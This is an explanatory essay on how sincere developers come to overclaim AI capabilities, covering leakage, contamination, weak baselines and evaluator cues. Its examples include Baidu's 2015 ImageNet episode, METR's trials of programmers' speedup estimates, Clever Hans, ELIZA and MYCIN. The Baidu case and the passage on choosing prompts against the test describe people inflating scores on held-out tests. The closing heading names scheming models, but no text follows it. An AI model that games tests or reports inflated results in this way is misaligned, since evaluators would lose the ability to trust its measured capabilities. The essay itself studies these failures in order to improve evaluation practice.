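# How sincere developers come to overclaim AI capabilities, and which practices caught it

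## What an honest overclaim is

An overclaim in artificial intelligence (AI) research is a statement that a system has a capability that the evidence offered for it does not show. The capability may be playing a game, reading an X-ray, translating a sentence or proving a theorem. An overclaim is sincere, or honest, when the people who made it believed it at the time, as far as the record shows. Such claims are about as old as the field, with examples ranging from programs of the 1950s to benchmark scores and mathematical results that researchers corrected in 2026.

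A claim can be an overclaim even if it later turns out to be true, because the definition concerns the evidence for it. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a Princeton University web page by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan on research that uses machine learning (ML), applies much the same standard. Kapoor and Narayanan write that when a result fails to reproduce, the claim may still be right, but the evidence falls short or the claim holds more narrowly than asserted. They do not take such failures as a sign of carelessness. Narayanan has had several in his own applied work and expects to have more.

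An episode counts as an honest overclaim if it meets three conditions. The developers made a public claim about what their system could do. Someone later found the specific fault behind the claim, such as a leaked test or a bug in the scoring (general doubt is not enough). And there is some evidence that the developers believed the claim: they published the data that exposed the fault, they corrected themselves, or they kept defending the result even when this harmed them. People who know that a result is false have good reason to withhold the data, so publishing it is fairly strong evidence of belief. A stubborn defence is weaker evidence, because people who cheat also defend their results.

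### Fraud, salesmanship and failed forecasts

Fraud differs from error mostly in state of mind, and the US rules for research supported by the Public Health Service treat it that way. The September 2024 rule covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism but "does not include honest error or differences of opinion," as quoted in the newsletter Report on Research Compliance (2024). The draft had defined honest error as "a mistake made in good faith"; according to Mondaq, a site for legal commentary, the regulators dropped the definition as unnecessary and kept the exception. ORI (2024), the US Office of Research Integrity, requires an institution that finds misconduct to state whether the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Someone can believe a figure and still have been reckless in arriving at it, so a sincere overclaim may still be negligent.

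Marketing exaggeration is harder to separate from honest overclaiming, because regulators who pursue it need not settle what the seller believed. Workado sold a detector of AI-written text as "98 percent" accurate. The company said it had developed the detector on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that the underlying model was trained or tuned only for academic writing. Independent testing on general-purpose content found 53 percent accuracy, as the National Law Review reports, which is about the same as guessing. The FTC's final order forbids the company to advertise accuracy without competent and reliable evidence, but it leaves open whether anyone at Workado believed the 98 percent figure. Without some sign of belief, the case does not count as an honest overclaim.

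A failed forecast differs from an honest overclaim because it concerns a system that does not yet exist. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, recalls that Elon Musk of Tesla called self-driving almost a solved problem in 2015, and that Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in 2017 that the vision could be realised "right now". Huang's wording is close to a capability claim, but it refers to no test result that anyone could check for faults. Thais counts all of this as "AI hype", meaning any claim about performance or capability made without proper empirical or theoretical support, whether by accident or to deceive. Honest overclaims are the accidental cases whose cause someone has traced.

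### The steps from a system to a claim

Developers build a system, choose a test, score the system's answers, interpret the score and report the result. A mistake at any of these steps can leave all the later ones looking sound.

Developers now build AI systems mostly by training them, which means collecting examples and adjusting the system until it handles them well. Many faults start in the examples. For instance, a team making a spam filter might save the same mailbox in both the training folder and the test folder.

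The choice of test matters because a test only stands in for the capability. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, argue that a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems) is an inference about capability, though it is usually presented as a direct measurement. They point out that everyone knows what success means for a program that detects a rare disease: it finds the disease where it is present and raises no false alarms, among the patients on whom doctors will use it. For general-purpose models, the link between score and capability is seldom spelled out, and a single question may require factual recall, command of language and several kinds of reasoning at once. The review *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) similarly reports that many benchmarks do not measure what they are said to measure, often because nobody has clearly defined it. For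 example, a firm might want a program that understands contracts, but test whether it can find the date of signature.

Scoring can introduce errors of its own, even when it looks mechanical. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) examined widely used benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in many steps, and found no assessment of the grading that would show how far to trust it. A score of 82 per cent on one of these benchmarks therefore does not establish 82 per cent of the intended capability. In a crude, invented example, a marking script might compare two empty fields, find them equal and award a point.

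Interpretation means inferring an ability from a score. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully showing it). Developers observe performance and infer competence. Suppose a program solves nine in ten arithmetic puzzles written in English. Its developers would be making a mistake if they concluded from this that it understands English.

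There is a little mathematics behind the danger. Jo and Wilson write the assumption behind most benchmark scores as

φ = θ + ε

where φ is the observed score, θ the true score and ε a random error that averages zero and is unrelated to ability. If that holds, a longer test gives a better estimate. For AI systems they add terms that are not random:

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

Here i is a question, s is the effect of its wording or structure, r is the effect of settings such as how much randomness the model uses in choosing its words, and g is the effect of context, such as standing instructions to the model. If one of these terms raises the system's score throughout a test, adding more questions of the same kind will not average it out. The developers will get the same inflated score with a smaller margin of error, and they will trust it more.

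Reporting is the last step, and developers can overstate even a sound result there. Thais gives the example of a paper that claims language understanding when its authors mean high accuracy on a set of multiple-choice questions. In an invented example, a team measures how well its program reads printed digits on one bank's cheques and titles the paper "Machines that read".

### The vocabulary, on one example

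Suppose a team trains a classifier to decide whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. The team tests it on 1,000 films from a city hospital, which takes the sickest patients, and 1,000 from a country hospital. Pneumonia appears in 800 of the city films and 100 of the country films. The city hospital's machine prints a small letter in the corner of every film. The numbers are invented, but real X-ray classifiers have failed in a similar way.

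The letter on the films is an *artifact*, an accidental regularity in data or measurement that lets a system score well without the capability being tested. A program that learns to answer "pneumonia" whenever it finds the letter has learned a *shortcut*, a rule that exploits an artifact and fails where the artifact is absent. At a third hospital, whose machine prints no letter, the program would label every patient healthy.

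A *baseline* is a simpler method run on the same test, to show how much of a score needs no special capability. Answering "healthy" every time gets 1,100 of the 2,000 films right, or 55 per cent. Looking only at the letter in the corner gets 800 city films and 900 country films right, or 85 per cent. A classifier that scores 88 per cent looks impressive compared with the first baseline, but much less so compared with the second. However, the team can only run the second baseline if it thinks of the corner, and then it would probably have cropped it out of the films.

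*Leakage* means that information reaches a model in training or testing which it would not have in real use. Say the program also receives the patient's chart, and the chart lists antibiotics that a doctor ordered after diagnosing pneumonia. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, cite a real study of this type, which used blood-pressure drugs as a clue for predicting high blood pressure. The letter in the corner is different, because a doctor at the city hospital would feed the program films that carry it. (Kapoor and Narayanan use the word more broadly, and count some cases of unrepresentative test data as leakage too.)

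*Contamination* is leakage in which the test questions or answers, exact or reworded, are in the training data. Suppose fifty of the test films are also in a public teaching collection, with their diagnoses, and the team trained on that collection. The test is contaminated, even if the copies were cropped. If the training data instead contains a different film of the same patient, that is leakage because the program may recognise the patient's ribs, but it is not contamination because the test film itself is not in the training data.

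An *evaluator cue* is help or credit that a judge unintentionally gives a system through signals, prompts or generous interpretation. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to count, got this kind of help from his questioners. Suppose the program writes "slight haziness, lower left, possibly normal". A radiologist who already knows the diagnosis may mark that as correct whether the patient is sick or healthy.

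A *held-out test* is a set of items kept from the developers and out of the training data until the system is final. Kapoor and Narayanan note that an impartial third party keeps these items in prediction contests, whereas most scientists who use machine learning have access to the entire dataset while they build. Holding films back guards against contamination, but it does nothing about the letter if the held-out films come from the same two hospitals. It also protects only as long as the developers cannot repeatedly score their system on the test.

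### Baidu and the ImageNet server, 2015

Repeated access to a held-out test caused the problem in one case at the very edge of honest overclaiming. ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs, and an annual contest built on it, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, was the leading test of image recognition in 2015. Teams sent their systems' answers to a server, which returned a score. *Deep Image* (2015), by Wu, Yan and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu, presented what it called a state-of-the-art system, running on a custom-built supercomputer. Baidu first announced an error rate of 5.98 per cent. In May it reported 4.58 per cent, against 4.8 for Google and 4.94 for Microsoft, according to AIwire's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing* (2015). Its lead over Google amounted to about 220 of the 100,000 test images.

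The contest's organisers reminded entrants in a notice from ImageNet (2015) that the server's upload page allowed two submissions a week. In a fuller notice on ImageNet, they reported that the Baidu team had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times from late November 2014 to mid-May 2015, including more than 40 times in five days of March. The limit would have allowed one team about 48 submissions over the whole period. The organisers explained that extra attempts let a team submit many nearly identical versions, keep whichever happens to score best, and choose its next line of research by what worked on the test itself. They told the team that its results were not directly comparable with anyone else's and asked Baidu not to enter for 12 months. They did not estimate how much of the 4.58 the extra submissions explained.

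Baidu's account changed within weeks. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologised for a "mistake", and the company at first called it an "honest mistake", as Stephen Chen reported in the *South China Morning Post*. After an internal inquiry, Baidu announced that a team leader had directed junior engineers to break the limit, and dismissed him. The authors withdrew *Deep Image*, citing a mistake related to server submissions. Wu told AIwire that the charge of cheating was baseless. He read the limit as applying to each person, which would let five authors submit about 260 times over the life of the project. Even on that reading, the five could submit only ten times a week, and he conceded that the team had twice exceeded ten. His reading also does not explain the 30 accounts.

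Observers disagreed about intent. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, in *AI 'cheating' scandal makes computer science sound like a sport* (2015), found Wu's explanation plausible. He saw a big difference between submitting too often to learn more about a model and doing so to game the contest, and he wanted someone to analyse the server's full record of submissions to find out which had happened. The blog post *A Look into Machine Learning's First Cheating Scandal* disagrees, arguing that the submissions bunch together just before the winning score and that a scientist of Wu's experience would not have done that by accident. Thais also treats the episode as cheating, done for marketing. A memo (2015) reposted on a web forum under the name of Andrew Ng, who led research at Baidu, blames the leader but gives a more innocent account of the engineers. They had heard that other organisations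 kept several accounts and, as specialists in computer systems, did not understand the danger of overfitting, which means tuning a system to the accidents of one set of data. The forum repost is weak evidence, and the bunched submissions are about as consistent with ignorance as with deceit.

The dispute was nearly all about whether Wu thought he was within the rules. Whether his overclaim was honest depends instead on whether he thought the system was the best in the world. He said he did, and he could have believed that even if he knowingly broke a contest rule. The case clearly shows how a held-out test becomes less reliable with repeated use, but it is too doubtful to serve as evidence about sincere error.

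### Why the known cases give no rate

Collections of such episodes include only the ones that somebody exposed. Kapoor and Narayanan found 22 papers, from 17 fields, that reported errors affecting 294 studies, and they call the total a lower bound because they had no coherent sample to draw on. Most of those papers had also examined only the text of the studies, where a fault in the code may not be visible. By May 2024 their list at Princeton University had grown to 41 papers from 30 fields, with 648 affected studies. Some of that growth must come from more people looking. The share of studies with problems varies widely within the list. One review of legal prediction found problems in 156 of 171 papers, and one of neuroimaging found them in 18 of 122. An average would mean little because the reviewers chose different literatures and looked for different faults.

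Estimating how common honest overclaims are requires sampling a whole literature, including papers without faults. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) started from 112,303 records that matched keywords for language models and kept 18,574 that evaluated one. They estimate that 52.5 per cent of the abstracts (95 per cent interval 47.3 to 57.9) state conclusions about "AI" in general when the authors had tested particular models. This is not a rate of honest overclaiming, because it includes papers reporting that AI fails at a task, and Gringras and Salahshoor do not judge whether any given abstract is wrong or whether its authors acted in good faith.

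Exposed cases are also unrepresentative. Famous claims attract more checking than obscure ones, and developers who publish their data are easier both to catch and to believe. A check that nobody ran caught nothing, however well it might have worked. The cases can show that a practice caught a particular error, and how, but not what share of errors it would catch or how many false claims have yet to be exposed.

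## How developers come to believe a false result

Accounts of exposed overclaims seldom describe what the developers were thinking while they built and tested the system. Evidence about that comes from what AI researchers have written about themselves and their colleagues, a few experiments, and surveys of published work, though these sources are not equally good.

### Names and first steps

The best-known account from inside the field is Drew McDermott's *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976). One mistake he accused his fellow AI researchers of was the "wishful mnemonic". Programmers have to name the parts of a program, and the names make no difference to how it runs. A loop called UNDERSTAND would work the same if it were called G0034, the name McDermott suggested instead. But a programmer who sees the word UNDERSTAND every day may come to take for granted that the program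 understands, which is what it was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott wrote that such a programmer may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself".

Renaming also works as a test, because someone who has to explain why G0034 amounts to understanding can only point to what the loop does. One of McDermott's examples was the General Problem Solver, a puzzle-solving program from the late 1950s. He thought the name had caused needless excitement and proposed "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" instead.

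Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) revived the argument and applied it to how researchers describe what programs do. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), a report on a workshop where she spoke on the same theme, gives the example of a program that extracts information from texts. People naturally say that the program is "reading", and then assume, without looking closely, that it does something much like what people do when reading. Mitchell considers analogy central to intelligence, so she doesn't ask anyone to give it up. If she is right about that, warning against loose words will not do much good by itself.

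Thais adds that developers use loose words partly because they do not understand in detail how their systems work. She cites a paper in which the company DeepMind described its program for playing the board game Go as operating "without human knowledge". Thais objects that people who understood the game had built it. The phrase is defensible if it means only that the program learned without records of human games. A reader who misses this narrower meaning will come away with a much larger claim, and over time an author might too.

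Mitchell also discusses an older criticism, the "first-step fallacy", a term coined by Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus used it for the belief that AI research has been inching along a continuum towards general AI since the first programs, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's modern examples are the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and OpenAI's language model GPT-3, each of which somebody called a step towards something much more general.

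GPT-3 is an awkward example in 2026 because it does look like a step. Later language models of the same general design write working software and do much else that GPT-3 could not. The people who called it a step at the time also had some evidence, because such models had been improving steadily as developers made them larger. Nobody had comparable evidence for Deep Blue, whose way of searching through chess moves carried over to little else. The fallacy is treating success at one task as enough to show that a method will generalise.

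All of this evidence is testimony, though McDermott knew the field well and his account fits some later admissions. In the 1980s, for example, Douglas Lenat admitted that much of his mathematics program's apparent inventiveness came from the language he had written it in. But neither McDermott nor Mitchell compared programmers who chose grand names with programmers who chose dull ones, and both picked their examples after the fact. McDermott ended by saying that most AI workers were responsible people who knew the pitfalls and did good work despite them, so it remains unclear how often a name misleads anyone.

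### Experiments on expectation

Psychologists have tested a related mechanism, in which people who expect a result help to produce it or see it when it is not there. In the classic study, *The Effect of Experimenter Bias on the Performance of the Albino Rat* (1963), Robert Rosenthal and Kermit Fode gave each of twelve students five rats to train in a simple maze. They told half of the students that their rats came from a strain bred to be good at mazes, and the other half that their rats came from a strain bred to be bad at them. In fact the rats were ordinary, and the labels were assigned at random. Over five days of ten runs each, the supposedly bright rats averaged about 2.3 correct runs a day and the supposedly dull ones about 1.5. Students with "bright" rats also said they had handled them more gently.

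The study was small because it compared students with different expectations, and there were only twelve students for the sixty rats. In 1968 the psychologists Theodore Barber and Maurice Silver reviewed about thirty experiments of this type and concluded that most did not clearly show the effect. Where it did appear, they argued, the students might have misjudged or misrecorded what happened, or even made up results, without influencing the animals at all. That was a serious objection to a theory about unintended influence. Unless the students made up results, it matters less for honest overclaims, because a student who miscounts in favour of a rat he believes to be clever has still deceived himself.

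METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, ran a much closer experiment. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large public software projects. They had worked on their projects for five years on average. Between February and June 2025, the programmers completed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs and adding features, which took about two hours each.

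Each programmer first listed the tasks and forecast how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the programmer could use AI on that task. Those who could mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with AI built in, and the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best available. Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

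so that a negative number means AI saved time. They also asked outside experts to predict the result, and paid them more for better predictions.

| Whose estimate | Change in time when programmers could use AI |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, forecast | −39% |
| 54 machine-learning experts, forecast | −38% |
| The 16 programmers, before the tasks | −24% |
| The 16 programmers, after the study | −20% |
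| Measured | +19% |

The measured slowdown is 19 per cent, with a wide confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The raw times differ by 34 per cent, but random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group, and the 19 per cent estimate corrects for this.

The programmers' forecasts for single tasks correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI, 0.59 without), so they knew which tasks would take long. They also reported these times themselves, and the times showed a slowdown. Yet when Becker and colleagues asked them at the end to estimate AI's overall effect, they reported almost the speedup they had expected. One likely reason is that nobody does the same task twice, so a programmer who finishes a job in two hours with AI never finds out how long it would have taken without it.

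Another possible reason is that the work felt easier. Screen recordings showed that with AI the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Some said that it took less effort. They may have mistaken ease for speed, but Becker and colleagues did not test whether this explained the belief. They looked at 21 factors that might have caused the slowdown itself and found evidence for five. One was over-optimism about AI. The programmers were free to ignore the tools when they didn't expect them to help, but they overestimated how much the tools would help.

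The trial is an imperfect example of how overclaims arise, because the programmers were judging somebody else's product and their reputations did not depend on it. Developers judging their own system have more reason to be hopeful, though they usually also have test scores to check their impressions against. Still, the trial shows that skilled people can use a system for weeks without noticing that they have misjudged even the direction of its effect. METR (2025) considered "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" a much more robust lesson than "AI slows down developers".

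The slowdown result is out of date. In August 2025 METR began a second trial with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones, and in February 2026 it reported results from more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). With AI allowed, tasks took the returning programmers 18 per cent less time (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new ones 4 per cent less (15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). Both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because the people and tasks that stood to gain most were missing. Some programmers declined to take part if they had to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The programmers' confidence in the tools, whether or not it was justified, therefore made it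 harder to measure how much the tools helped.

Evidence from later in 2026 points to larger gains, though none of it repeats the original comparison. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) was a pilot study that gave every participant eight hours and a randomly assigned AI model to make the same program run faster. Those with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. The design avoids the recruitment problem because nobody has to give up AI, but without a group working unaided, it can only measure the gain from one model to the next, not the gain from using AI at all.

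METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) covered a whole company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, or between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

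It is harder to tell whether people have become better at judging the gain. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording, when asked about the value of their work, which is closer to what an employer cares about. METR looked closely at the seven people with the most extreme answers. It could inspect the public work of two, and was confident that both had overstated the gain in value.

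METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group in the survey. Knowing about the 2025 trial may have made them more accurate, which is the explanation METR weakly favours, but they may also have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps less. When METR published the survey, the 2025 trial was the only study it knew of that had compared people's beliefs about a quantity with measurements of the same quantity for the same people.

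### Innocent habits of testing

A developer can also come to believe a false result through ordinary choices about how to run a test. *Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech, Vazquez and colleagues, 2024) lists 44 practices that can make a reported result partly spurious or hard to check, and labels 26 of them as plausibly accidental and the other 18 as not.

Developers can use a weakly tuned baseline by accident. Most AI methods have settings that someone has to adjust for the method to work well. Suppose a team spends six months adjusting its new system, then compares it with an older method left on its original settings. The new system wins, and the team sees nothing wrong because nobody meant to rig the comparison. Outsiders have difficulty telling this apart from deliberately picking a weak rival, though Leech and colleagues treat the two as separate practices. They cite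 a finding about papers in which machine learning beat standard numerical methods on a common class of equations in physics. Of those papers, 79 per cent had used a weak baseline, but the figure does not show how many of the researchers knew.

Choosing the best prompt after seeing the scores is similar. A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do, and on hard tasks a better one can add about ten percentage points to the score. A team might try a dozen wordings on the test itself and report the highest score, believing it has found the right way to ask. Some of the improvement may be real, but some will be luck, as with Baidu's repeated submissions to ImageNet. Leech and colleagues allow that this could be innocent, but they do not allow the same for choosing the best technical settings afterwards, such as how much randomness the model uses. It is hard to see why one would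 be more deliberate than the other.

Leech and colleagues are also severe on "reification", their word for treating a score on a narrow test as the general ability. They label it as not accidental. McDermott's complaint was that researchers mislead themselves this way without noticing, and he seems more likely to be right, at least about some of them. The labels are Leech and colleagues' own judgement, and nobody interviewed the researchers concerned. They also don't estimate how common any of the practices are. Their most useful observation about causes is that publication usually requires the designers of a method to certify that their own method is the best. These designers want their system to win, and they also tune the systems it is compared with.

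Companies also choose which results to announce. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) found 231 different benchmarks in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Of these benchmarks, 63.2 per cent were highlighted by only one developer, and 38.5 per cent appeared in the announcement of only one model. A reader comparing models from two companies will often find no benchmark that both companies mention.

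The companies also disagreed about what the tests measured. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, and its makers describe it as one, but only 53.7 per cent of the announcements that used it did. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai sometimes filed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "coding" to "cost-efficient intelligence". This is another case of McDermott's wishful mnemonic, but here the flattering name belongs to the test instead of the program. Criticism of a test also had little visible effect on its use. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published literature contradicted the official answers to about 29 per cent of the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a popular test of expert knowledge. More than 60 per cent of the year's mentions of that benchmark came after the report.

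Baack and colleagues conclude that companies use benchmarks largely to tell a story of progress that suits their market position. They may be right, but announcements are poor evidence of what anyone believed. A marketing department can pick five flattering results out of fifty while the engineers know all fifty. The study also recorded only what companies chose to highlight, so it cannot show which results they left out.

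### Do developers' scores hold up?

If developers regularly fooled themselves while running their tests, outsiders who ran the same tests should get lower scores. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own benchmark evaluations, made this comparison for GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult questions in chemistry, physics and biology. It took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and calculated

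z = (developer's score − Epoch's score) ÷ standard error of Epoch's score

A z-score above about 2 or below about -2 would mean that chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the reported and measured scores. No gap came close to that. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick had the largest excess, with a reported score of 69.8 per cent and a measured score of 67.0, for a z-score of 1. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a reported score of 85.7 per cent and a measured score of 84.5. Epoch AI concluded that systematic over-estimation is rare.

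Six of the eight reported scores were slightly higher than Epoch's, and the average excess was about 0.7 of a percentage point. If each score were equally likely to be higher or lower than Epoch's, at least six of eight would be higher about one time in seven, so this is weak evidence of an upward bias. One of the two lower scores was not the developer's own. Mistral had published none, so Epoch AI used a third party's figure that the company had endorsed. But the comparison could not have detected a small bias, because with standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, it would flag a single model only if the developer's score was roughly 4 to 6 points too high.

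The agreement is still impressive, because Epoch AI warns that running a benchmark involves so many small choices that two scores are hard to compare. It is evidence against the idea that leading developers routinely publish badly inflated scores, at least on this benchmark and for models released between 2023 and 2025. It does not rule out errors that would affect both runs. A model that had seen the test questions in training would score just as well when Epoch AI tested it as when its developer did. People can also misread a correct score.

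Expectation is the only one of these mechanisms that anyone has tested experimentally, and the evidence is modest, coming from twelve students working with rats and sixteen programmers using tools they had not built. The evidence for the effects of names and early progress is anecdotal, though the anecdotes come from people who knew the work. Weak baselines and selected prompts do distort scores, but it is only an assumption, if a reasonable one, that the developers who use them often do so innocently. A direct test would be inexpensive. Several teams could write down what they expect their systems to score on an unseen test, then run it and check whether their predictions tend to be too high or too low.

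## Blind tests and the cues evaluators give

One precaution against the effects of expectation is a blind test, which withholds the information people would need to help a result along. The person asking the questions does not know the right answers, or the person marking the answers does not know who gave them. The classic demonstration of the need for blind tests involved a horse called Clever Hans.

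### Clever Hans

In 1904 Wilhelm von Osten, a retired mathematics teacher in Berlin, had a horse named Hans that seemed able to do arithmetic, read, spell, keep track of the calendar and recognise musical notes. Hans gave most of his answers by tapping a hoof. Von Osten had spent four years teaching him with a counting frame and pins, much as he might have taught a child. Hans also answered strangers when von Osten was away, so his performance did not look like a circus trick.

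That September a commission of thirteen men, including a circus manager, a zoo director, a physiologist and the psychologist Carl Stumpf, examined the horse in two sessions of more than four hours each. They wanted to find out whether anyone was signalling to Hans on purpose. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands, while the circus manager, Paul Busch, watched his behaviour as a whole. Nobody saw a signal. The commission unanimously ruled out tricks, and it also ruled out unintentional signs "of the kind which are at present familiar". Many people wrongly took this to mean the experts thought Hans could reason.

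The commission had tried a blind test. Someone gave Hans a number and left, and von Osten, who did not know the number, came back and asked Hans to do a sum with it. The test was not fully blind, since the onlookers would have known the number. In five attempts Hans nearly always tapped the original number instead of the answer. The members excused the first two failures because the man who gave the number had told Hans to "repeat" it. They mentioned the series in their published report but left out that Hans had mostly failed it.

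Stumpf then organised a proper investigation, and his co-worker Oskar Pfungst ran the experiments. Pfungst (1911), in *Clever Hans*, compared trials in which the questioner knew the answer with trials in which nobody present knew it. For example, he held up number cards so that only the horse could see them. To test addition, he and von Osten each whispered a number in the horse's ear, without knowing the other's.

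| Task | Right when the questioner did not know | Right when the questioner knew |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number on a card | 8% of 49 | 98% of 42 |
| Finding a written word | 0 of 12 | 14 of 14 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 3 of 31 | 29 of 31 |
| Counting balls on a frame | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

Hans did no better when von Osten himself asked some of the card questions. When von Osten had not seen the card, Hans tapped 14 for 8, 8 for 4 and 17 for 10. These answers were all too high, as one would expect if he was waiting for a signal to stop. Hans did somewhat better on calendar questions, with 4 right out of 14, but his keeper had been standing nearby and knew those four dates.

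Hans depended on people for his answers, but Pfungst did not yet know how. To test whether the horse needed to see the questioner, Pfungst put large blinders on him. Hans got only 2 answers right in the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89 per cent right in the 56 in which he could. The result was less clear with smaller blinders, which von Osten had supplied. In about a third of those trials Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had seen the questioner, and Hans got 72 per cent of them right. Anyone who counted those uncertain trials as blind would have concluded that Hans did not need to see the questioner, and several earlier observers had made that mistake.

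Pfungst found the cue by watching von Osten. After asking a question, von Osten leaned forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, von Osten's head jerked up a little, and Hans stopped. Two observers with stopwatches, one watching the man and one the horse, helped establish that the head usually moved first. Pfungst then made the movements deliberately. He asked for 13, stayed bent over until the count reached 20, and got 20. Even though he knew about the cue, his own head still moved involuntarily when he concentrated on a number.

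Von Osten theorized that Hans could hear questions that people only thought, and he tested this with ear-muffs and other barriers. As he had predicted, Hans failed in 19 of the 20 trials in which the sound supposedly could not reach him and succeeded in all 28 in which it could. When Pfungst repeated the tests, Hans got some answers right with his hearing supposedly blocked, and he did just as well when Pfungst did not think the question. Von Osten's own cues had apparently produced the results that supported his false theory. He continued to exhibit Hans afterwards, and Stumpf considered him honest but self-deceived.

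The panel was well qualified to detect deliberate signals, such as those Busch knew from trainers, but the horse was responding to involuntary movements. Stumpf had suspected something like an involuntary whisper, and could not believe that a horse would see a movement that Busch had missed. Even after Stumpf published the explanation, spectators who knew what to look for still insisted that there were no movements. The blind trials could expose the horse's dependence on the cue without anyone having to see it. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, by Pathak, Gupta and Jain, describes how researchers now use the horse's name for AI systems that rely on shortcuts, such as image classifiers that go by the background.

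### ELIZA and MYCIN

People unintentionally helped early computer programs in a different way, by reading more into the output than was there. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist. It looked for key words in the user's sentence, changed words such as "my" to "your", and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. If it found no key word, it typed something like "Please go on". Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. Some psychiatrists thought that programs of this type might one day treat patients.

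ELIZA is an example of an evaluator cue without a developer's overclaim, because Weizenbaum did not claim that the program understood anything. In his 1966 paper he explained how it worked, partly to dispel that impression, and warned that the illusion of understanding was easy to create. In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he described his shock at how little contact with the program it took to produce the illusion.

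Hiding that ELIZA was a program would not have solved this problem, because people who thought they were talking to a therapist would probably have read even more into the replies. A fairer test would have mixed ELIZA's replies with a real therapist's and asked judges to rate them all without knowing the source.

In the 1970s, a team at Stanford University ran a blind test of MYCIN, an expert system (a program that applies rules drawn from human specialists) that recommended antibiotics for serious infections. An earlier evaluation, on blood infections, had gone well but was hard to interpret because, as *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* explains, it was not blinded and the specialists disagreed among themselves about the best treatment. If specialists approve of three-quarters of a program's prescriptions, that result is hard to judge without knowing what share of a colleague's they would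 approve of.

In *Antimicrobial Selection by a Computer* (1979), Yu, Fagan and colleagues compared MYCIN's prescriptions with people's. They collected ten prescriptions for each of ten meningitis cases. One came from MYCIN, and the others came from five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a specialist in training, a junior doctor, a medical student and the doctors who had treated the patient. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions, which came in random order and in a form that did not reveal which was MYCIN's. They found 65 per cent of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with between 42.5 and 62.5 per cent for each of the five faculty specialists and 30 per cent for the student.

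Eight judges each rated the advice on ten cases. They judged MYCIN's advice acceptable in 52 of the 80 ratings and the best specialist's in 50. That difference is far too small to show that MYCIN was better, but the blind test does support the claim that its advice on these cases was about as acceptable as a specialist's.

The blind design also kept judges' bias for or against computers prescribing drugs from affecting MYCIN's score. That score, 65 per cent, would have looked poor without the comparison with human experts, whose advice other experts rated even lower. Acceptable advice on paper did not show that MYCIN was ready for use with patients, and hospitals never adopted it for routine care.

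### Nim Chimpsky and scheming models

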